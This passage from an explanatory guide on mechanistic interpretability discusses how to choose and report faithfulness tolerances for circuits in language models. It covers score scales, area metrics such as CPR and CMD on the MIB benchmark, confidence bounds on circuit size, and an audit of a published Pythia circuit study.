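A worse problem is that basing the tolerance on the model's own variation makes it more lenient for unstable models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the accuracy of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, ranged from 30% to 67% depending on how common the tokens in the prompt were. A tolerance of 37 percentage points, the width of that range, would accept a circuit that got everything wrong on the hardest group. Using variation between training seeds has the same drawback and requires several trained copies of the model.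 Rewording a prompt can also raise or lower accuracy, whereas a circuit's loss recurs every time someone uses it. The model's variation is more useful as a lower limit on the tolerance, since there is little point in a tolerance much smaller than the effect of changing a few words.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size is a poor way to set a tolerance, because a circuit can beat them all and still lose a fifth of the model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. The circuits for Pythia-70m kept only 80% to 89% of the model's accuracy, while those for three larger models kept at least 93%.

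Comparing a circuit with larger random circuits doesn't make the test much more informative. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports an IOI circuit with 0.4% of the model's nodes that was more faithful than 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the nodes. That circuit could still lose more accuracy than its users can accept. The gap between a circuit and random circuits of equal size also has to vanish as k approaches 144, because any circuit with all 144 heads is the full model.

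Most papers set the tolerated loss by convention. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender, looks for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of the model's performance, testing sizes in steps of 10,000 edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) requires 85% and cites an earlier paper for the procedure. Elimadi treats 85% almost as part of the definition of a circuit, and calls anything below it a partial subgraph. Toxicology also has a default, 10%, but it reflects what animal studies can detect.

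A shared convention makes papers comparable only if they also use the same scale. The 85% in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* is an average of faithfulness scores calculated for each pair of prompts, so it isn't comparable with an 85% calculated by dividing one average by another.

A conventional cutoff does the least harm when the conclusion doesn't depend on it. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) first kept the top 2.5% of edges for every task. It then repeated the analysis on Qwen3-8B using the smallest circuit for each task with faithfulness above 0.85. The separation between language and arithmetic circuits became clearer, so objecting to the 0.85 cutoff gives little reason to doubt this result. The same objection would matter more for a claim about the size of one circuit, because that size depends on the cutoff.

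### What 90% means on different scales

A cutoff at 90% of full accuracy sounds stricter than it is, because the circuit gets credit for answers that guessing would also get right. If the full model's accuracy is a, guessing gives c, and the rule asks for a share r of full accuracy, then the share of above-chance performance required is

F = 1 − (1 − r) × a / (a − c)

| Task | Full accuracy | 90% of full accuracy | Share of above-chance performance |
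|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices (running example) | 0.96 | 0.864 | 79% |
| Two choices | 0.70 | 0.630 | 65% |
| Two choices | 0.55 | 0.495 | Below guessing |
| Four choices | 0.70 | 0.630 | 84% |

The rule is most lenient where the full model is least accurate. In the third row, even a circuit with no heads would pass. With a cutoff at 80% of full accuracy, such a circuit would pass on any two-choice task where the full model scores 0.625 or less.

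Requiring 90% of above-chance performance removes this problem. In the running example, it raises the required accuracy to 0.914 and the first passing size from 20 heads to 60. If a paper reports "90% of performance" without naming the scale, readers can't tell which requirement it used, even though the choice triples the circuit size in this example.

The zero point needs the same care, because a fully ablated model doesn't always perform at chance. In MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, ablated components take their values from a counterfactual prompt with a different correct answer, so the empty circuit tends to give that other answer the higher logit. If its logit difference is as large as the full model's but opposite in sign, a circuit that gives both answers equal logits scores F = 0.50, and a circuit with F = 0.90 has only 80% of the full logit difference. With a neutral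 replacement, such as a sentence with three unrelated names, equal logits would give a score near 0.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

Published values of F can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied garden-path sentences, whose openings mislead the reader about their grammar. One circuit in a Pythia model had a faithfulness of 3.48, and another 0.20. Rai and colleagues report −0.85 for a circuit in GPT-2 on an IOI variant with three people, even though they had found the circuit using sentences of that kind.

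A score above 1 means the circuit's margin is larger than the full model's, which counts against the circuit only if the claim is that it reproduces the model. In that case the tolerance should apply to |1 − F|, so 3.48 is a much worse score than 0.20. Shi and colleagues define faithfulness this way, as the distance between the circuit's score and the model's. If the claim is only that the circuit can do the task, the tolerance should limit only losses.

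A negative score normally means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model, so it fails on either reading. Replacing negative scores with 0 before averaging would hide how badly some circuits do. Scores slightly below 0 or above 1 can also be due to chance. In the running example, a circuit as accurate as the full model would score above 1 in about half of all experiments. Lowering those scores to 1 would bias the average downwards.

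Some scores fall outside the range because of the denominator. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They scored answers by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, the model scored higher on the altered prompt (0.39) than on the original (0.17). The circuit scored 0.09, worse than the model on either prompt, yet its F was 1.32 because both the numerator and the denominator were negative.

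Wu and Barez propose a bounded score instead:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − F|, 1)

NDF is 0.8 for both F = 0.8 and F = 1.2, and 0 when F is at most 0 or at least 2. The circuit above has an NDF of 0.68. Keeping NDF between 0 and 1 stops single questions from dominating an average, but NDF still depends on the denominator. On another question, the circuit's score differed from the full model's by 0.14, and its NDF was 0 because the full and ablated models' scores differed by only 0.12. If they had differed by 0.43, as on a third question, the same 0.14 gap would have given an NDF of 0.67. Researchers who use NDF should therefore also report the raw scores of the circuit, the full model and the ablated model.

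### Averaging over all sizes

One way to avoid a cutoff is to summarise the whole curve by an area. Mueller and colleagues note that people mean two things by a circuit: the part of the model that does the task well, or the smallest part that replicates the model's behaviour, including its failures. MIB has one measure for each. With k as the proportion of the model's edges kept, from 0 to 1,

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

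CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The running example, which uses heads instead of edges, has a CPR of 0.86 and a CMD of 0.14 if the points are joined by straight lines. The two add up to 1 only because this curve never goes above 1.

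MIB approximates the areas from circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. To compare different kinds of component, it counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. It includes only model-task pairs where the full model is at least 75% accurate.

In the original benchmark, EAP-IG and related gradient methods did best, along with a method that learns which edges to keep. Circuits made of edges did better than circuits made of nodes. Discovery with counterfactual replacement values did better than the alternatives, though this may partly be because the test also uses counterfactual values. MIB includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right edges. On that model, the older method EAP did better with mean ablation (an AUROC of 0.78) than with counterfactual values (0.73). On IOI in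 GPT-2 small, however, mean ablation gave a much worse CMD (0.29) than counterfactual values did (0.03).

#### The 2025 shared task

A 2025 workshop on interpretability, BlackboxNLP, ran an open competition on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report entries from three teams on finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores from four discovery methods. Another scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The third kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how the program selects edges from them. These are the results for IOI on the hidden test set:

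| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure. The top entry's CPR of 2.43 means that its faithfulness averaged well over 1 across the sizes, so it found circuits that exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer. That is a success if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but not if it is to reproduce the model.

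In their entry on edge selection, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) recalculated EAP-IG's scores on ten bootstrap samples and found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign between samples on IOI. An edge with an unstable sign may help or hurt, so their filter drops it. They also tried reserving a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replacing the usual greedy selection with an exact search for the connected circuit with the highest total score.

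On the GPT-2 small validation prompts, the filter improved CPR from 2.93 to 3.19 but worsened CMD from 0.041 to 0.097. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used it only for CPR. For CMD, they reserved places for positive edges instead. On the public test sets, their chosen methods beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases on each measure. Many of the gains are tiny, such as a CMD of 0.0294 instead of 0.0308, and have no error bars. One of the tasks has only 50 test questions.

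The filter is also less strict than it looks. It keeps an edge if a 95% interval for its score lies entirely on one side of a threshold, and calculates that interval by dividing the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by √10. But that standard deviation is already the standard error, so dividing it makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be, and running more bootstrap samples would narrow it further. Some edges with uncertain signs therefore pass.

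### What an area hides

Two very different curves can have the same area. Suppose a researcher tests circuits of 1, 10 and 100 heads in two models with 100 heads each:

| Heads kept | F, model A | F, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With straight lines between the points, both curves have an average height of 0.882. But model A reaches F = 0.60 with 1 head, while model B needs 10. Model B also reaches F = 0.85 with 10 heads, which model A reaches only with the full model.

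The spacing of the size axis can also change which model ranks higher. The range from 10 to 100 heads takes up 91% of the width on a linear axis but half on a logarithmic axis, where the averages become 0.80 for A and 0.69 for B. If B scored 0.86 at 10 heads instead of 0.85, it would have the larger area on the linear axis but still have the smaller area on the logarithmic one. Either axis is valid, and the function described in *Area under curve*, from the circuit research code library auto_circuit, lets the user choose, so anyone reporting an area has to state which axis they used.

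MIB computes areas over the proportion of edges on a linear scale, so circuits with more than a fifth of the model's edges take up 80% of the width. Random edges score a CMD of about 0.75 on several models. A method would get that score if its circuits recovered nothing with up to half of the edges and everything with all of them, with a straight line between those points. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% would have a CMD of about 0.015. The best published scores are in this range, so they are very weak evidence about circuits with less than 1% of the edges, the ones people might hope to understand.

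Real curves do cross, as in Elimadi's comparison of the ordinary GPT-2 small with a copy trained to resist adversarial inputs. The ordinary model needed fewer edges to reach F = 0.70, and the two tied at 0.80 and 0.85. But the adversarially trained model needed only 1,000 edges to reach 0.90 and 2,000 to reach 0.95, while the ordinary model needed 4,000 and 16,000. The ordinary model scored better on area under the curve, so someone who saw only the area would pick the model that needs eight times as many edges to reach 0.95.

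An area is a reasonable way to compare discovery methods over many tasks, because it uses every point and one circuit that scores well by chance can't change it much. But it doesn't show how small a circuit can be and still be sufficient. The running example's CPR of 0.86 does not correspond to any number of heads, and about two thirds of that area comes from circuits with more than 60 heads.

### Reporting size as a function of tolerance

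A better summary for a sufficiency claim is the ablation curve with its axes swapped, so that tolerated loss is on the horizontal axis and the required circuit size is on the vertical axis. Readers can then look up the size for their own tolerance.

If the curve dips, it can cross the same tolerance at more than one circuit size. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using pessimistic unfaithfulness, the largest value of |1 − F| at a given size or any larger one. The same method works for lost accuracy. In the running example, the 20-head circuit loses 0.090, but its pessimistic loss is 0.105 because the curve dips at 30 heads. Taking the largest of several noisy losses tends to overstate the loss, so a sufficiency claim based on it is conservative.

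For each tolerance, the next table gives the smallest size whose pessimistic loss is within that tolerance, with a band around it. The lower end of the band is the smallest circuit that the data don't rule out, because its one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound reaches the required accuracy. The upper end is the smallest circuit certified by testing from large to small. As before, the calculation treats the full model's accuracy as exact.

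| Tolerated loss | Accuracy required | Measured size | Band, 200 prompts | Band, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 90 | 60–144 | 60–144 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 60 | 40–90 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 40 | 20–60 | 20–40 |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 20 | 15–40 | 15–20 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 15 | 15–20 | 15 |

In the table, the choice between tolerances of 0.15 and 0.20 matters little, since both require about 15 to 20 heads. Tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the measured size from 60 heads to 90, and at 0.02 even 800 prompts are too few to certify any circuit smaller than the full model. A band with a single value, such as 60, means only that no other tested size fits. The true crossing could still be anywhere above 40 heads and up to 60.

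Each row is valid for a tolerance fixed in advance. A reader who picks the most attractive row after seeing the results needs bounds that hold for all sizes at once. The Bonferroni correction for eight sizes provides these bounds, but the certified circuits are larger. With 800 prompts and a tolerance of 0.05, the certified size rises from 60 heads to 90.

A single circuit size is still necessary when someone has to choose one circuit, for instance to run it in place of the model or assign people to study its heads. The intended use then determines how much loss is acceptable, so the researcher can set the tolerance before looking at the curve. An abstract also has room for only one or two numbers. If no use suggests a tolerance, the abstract can give two sizes, such as 40 heads for a loss of 0.10 and 60 for a loss of 0.05, to show how quickly the required size grows as the tolerance shrinks.

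## Writing the report and checking someone else's

The rules give circuit sizes from 20 to 94 heads on the running example. Every rule in this table that needs a cutoff uses 90% of full accuracy (0.864).

| Rule | 200 prompts | 800 prompts | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First passing size | 20 | 20 | Smallest tested circuit that scored at least 0.864 |
| Passing from here on | 40 | 40 | Smallest tested circuit that scored at least 0.864, as did all larger ones |
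| Isotonic regression | 40 | 40 | Smallest tested size that passes after averaging out the dip at 30 heads |
| Fitted curve | 26 | 26 | Size at which an S-shaped curve reaches 0.864 |
| Upper limit on the fitted size | 30 | 28 | Highest plausible value for that crossing, if the curve has the right shape |
| Lower confidence bound | 60 | 40 | Smallest tested circuit shown to have a true accuracy of at least 0.864 |
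| No detectable loss | 60 | 90 | Smallest tested circuit whose loss the experiment failed to detect |
| No-significant-effect size | 57 | 94 | Size at which the fitted curve reaches the lower bound on the full model's accuracy |

The first four sizes don't change because the proportions of correct answers are the same in both versions of the experiment. The upper limit and the size from the lower confidence bound fall because a larger experiment provides more evidence that a smaller circuit is good enough. The no-effect sizes rise because a larger experiment can detect smaller losses.

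The size from the lower confidence bound is the best headline number for a claim that a certain number of heads is enough. It refers to a circuit that the researcher tested, and a small experiment can't make it look better. The fitted upper limit of 30 heads is less suitable because the 30-head circuit scored below the cutoff.

### A model results paragraph

Interpretability has no agreed format for such results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls for standard evaluation protocols, benchmarks and reporting practices so that readers can compare findings. Until these exist, each paper has to state its own settings. *CircuitKIT* states some of its settings in one sentence, which gives the default score, sparsity and random seed for all its experiments and explains that ratios below zero are real results.

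A paragraph for the running example needs some details that the data set leaves open, such as the ablation rule and the source of the prompts. With these filled in, the version with 800 prompts could read:

> We ranked the model's 144 attention heads on 5,000 discovery prompts and fixed ten circuit sizes before scoring any test prompts. At each size, we kept the top-ranked heads and all MLP layers. We replaced every other head's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt with three unrelated names (resample ablation). We measured accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct name had the higher logit, on 800 test prompts not used for ranking. The full model scored 0.960, and the model with all heads ablated scored 0.500. We wanted a shortlist of heads to study by hand, so we decided in advance to accept a loss of up to a tenth of the full model's accuracy, which put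 the cutoff at 0.864. We tested circuits from largest to smallest and stopped when the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound fell below the cutoff. The smallest circuit to pass had 40 heads, with an accuracy of 0.890 and a lower bound of 0.870. It lost 68 of the full model's correct answers and gained 12, and it also passed a paired test that allows for error in the full model's score. We cannot tell from these data whether circuits of 20 and 30 heads are also good enough. At 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 144 heads, accuracy was 0.500, 0.560, 0.690, 0.800, 0.870, 0.855, 0.890, 0.930, 0.950 and 0.960. All prompts came from the same ten templates and the ranking came from a single discovery run, so the result applies only to this circuit on these templates.

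With 200 prompts, the same paragraph would report 60 heads, an accuracy of 0.930 and a lower bound of 0.894. An abstract could shorten the result to "40 of 144 heads keep at least 90% of the model's accuracy under resample ablation (95% confidence)". Even the shortest version should name the ablation rule.

The claim in the paragraph is only that these heads are enough. A claim that they are the mechanism needs more evidence. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating discovery on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies. They also recommend repeating discovery with different replacement values, to separate the core of the circuit from parts that appear under only one setting. Zhang and colleagues' advice to publish component counts and the empty circuit's score applies to either claim.

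#### Why every setting belongs in the report

Mahale measured how much a written conclusion can change when a researcher varies settings within a defensible range. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 IOI results into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement identified which layers (early, middle or late) mainly produce the behaviour and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

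Two results picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, came from 41% of the results, and the next, that it is in late layers, came from 28%. Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59%, a larger drop than from fixing any other single setting. Fixing the ablation method reduced it only to 70%, even though the ablation method and its replacement prompts explained most of the variation in circuit size. A report that states the ablation method but not the evaluation metric therefore leaves out the setting that affected disagreement most.

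Some of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. These figures weight every combination of settings equally, including ones that few researchers would choose, but they show that "a circuit in the late layers" is an incomplete result without the settings that produced it.

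A report should also include failed searches. In Mahale's experiment, the threshold rule yielded no acceptable circuit for 52% of the combinations, and for 78% of those that used the sufficiency metric. A reader who saw only the successes would think sufficient circuits were much easier to find than they were. Mahale also fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, which made it harder to present either outcome as a surprise.

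### Auditing a published circuit

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about minimal circuits. The criteria include evidence of sufficiency and necessity, a small circuit, held-out data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, stability across random seeds, and trying different ways of breaking ties. Ties can arise because a search that removes one component at a time may have to choose between two that seem equally unimportant. An example explanation of an IOI circuit met most of the criteria but failed on ties and on repeated starts.

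These items are useful, but a paper could satisfy all of them without justifying its cutoff or giving an interval for its score. The justification and the interval both matter in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou et al., 2026), which is more careful than most studies.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether language models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes an edge if ablating it changes the model's output by less than a threshold, so higher thresholds give smaller circuits.

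They tried 11 thresholds for each of five Pythia models and scored the results on 225 validation prompts. They kept a threshold only if no other gave both a smaller circuit and outputs closer to the full model's. They then required at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, a KL divergence below 0.5 and a circuit size within an expected range. A human reviewer chose one threshold per model from those that remained.

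| Model | Edges in the chosen circuit | Share of full accuracy | KL divergence | Edges at the two neighbouring thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 436 | 85.0% | 0.238 | 295 and 590 |
| Pythia-160m | 1,396 | 96.3% | 0.284 | 904 and 2,138 |
| Pythia-410m | 3,444 | 96.8% | 0.285 | 2,073 and 5,949 |
| Pythia-1b | 939 | 94.1% | 0.485 | 551 and 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,097 | 94.1% | 0.499 | 1,197 and 3,770 |

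#### What the paper documents well

Bayat Makou and colleagues used separate prompts for discovery, threshold selection and testing. After fixing the thresholds, they extracted 75 circuits, 15 per model, and scored each on 225 test prompts. All 60 circuits from the four larger models kept at least 80% of full accuracy. Two of the 15 from Pythia-70m fell to between 73% and 76%.

The paper also specifies the ablation precisely and reports results under other types of ablation. The main results use resample ablation of individual edges. Under mean ablation, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across models, and under zero ablation it was close to zero in the three largest models. The circuits are therefore sufficient under resample ablation, but not in general.

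The unit of ablation mattered just as much. Accuracy was 12% when only the edges shared by all Pythia-1.4b circuits stayed active, but 97% when every component with at least one of those edges kept all its outgoing connections.

#### What a reader cannot recover

The description of the selection step gives no reason for the 80% and 0.5 limits, no numbers for the expected size ranges and no explanation of the reviewer's choices. Another researcher with the same 11 candidates could apply part of the filter but could not repeat the final decision. The paper plots the threshold search results for only two of the five models.

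It is also unclear which limit determined the circuit sizes. Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b kept 94% of full accuracy, far above the required 80%, but their KL divergences were just below the limit of 0.5. The KL limit therefore probably excluded smaller circuits that would have met the accuracy limit. A KL divergence of 0.499 is so close to the limit that a different set of 225 prompts might have excluded the chosen circuit too. On the test prompts, the KL divergence averaged over all conditions was 0.52 for Pythia-1b and 0.56 for Pythia-1.4b, so on average the final circuits exceeded the limit used to select them.

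For Pythia-70m, the accuracy limit is the one the circuit may not meet. The full model answered 140 of the 225 validation prompts correctly, so the 80% limit required 112, and the circuit answered 119. The circuit's one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.474, which is below the required accuracy of 0.498 if the full model's score is treated as exact. A paired comparison could give a different result, but it requires the answers to individual prompts. The circuit would just pass that comparison if the model also answered all 119 of those prompts correctly, and would fail if the model got even one of them wrong.

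The comparison with 100 random edge sets isn't enough to settle these questions, especially since the edges in a random set didn't have to connect. On the paper's second task, choosing between "is" and "are", random sets were right at most 0.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The baseline was very easy to beat because the replacement values came from a prompt with the opposite answer.

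#### One more analysis

The most useful addition would be to score all 11 candidates for each model on fresh prompts and publish their size, accuracy and KL divergence. The most compute-intensive part is already done, since the threshold searches took about 289 of the project's 736 GPU-hours. If the 1,197-edge circuit in Pythia-1.4b also kept 80% of full accuracy, readers would know that the reported 2,097 edges resulted from the KL limit or the reviewer's choice. If its accuracy collapsed, the larger circuit would be much better justified. Publishing the result for each prompt would also allow paired bounds.

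This analysis would probably not change the paper's main conclusion, that structurally different circuits can do the same job. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changed how well circuits transferred between groups of common and rare words by at most 5.5 percentage points. It also changed circuit sizes by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8, so the sizes depend much more on the threshold than the conclusion about transfer does.

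### Signs of a weak report

Sometimes a report's conclusion contradicts its results. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that checks interpretability research against its code and results. The evaluator gave a failing grade to one write-up of an IOI circuit because it concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, when the circuit's measured performance retention was −4.2%. Most problems are less obvious, and finding them requires checking how the researcher reached the number.

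A cutoff with no stated reason is a warning sign, especially if the circuit barely passes. The reader can try a slightly stricter cutoff and see how much the first passing size changes. In the running example, raising the requirement from 90% to 95% of full accuracy triples it.

That check is impossible if the paper gives only one circuit and its score. The full curve can fit in a single plot. Gao and colleagues put the task loss on one axis and the size of the smallest circuit that achieves it on the other.

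Another sign is that the report uses the same prompts to select the circuit and to score it. This can happen even when the report says "held-out data", because the prompts may have been held out from the ranking but used to choose the circuit's size. The reader should look for a separate score on prompts used for neither the ranking nor the choice of size.

Finally, a paper may treat a non-significant difference as no difference. If it reports "no significant loss" without an upper limit on the loss, the reader can't tell how large a loss the experiment could have missed.
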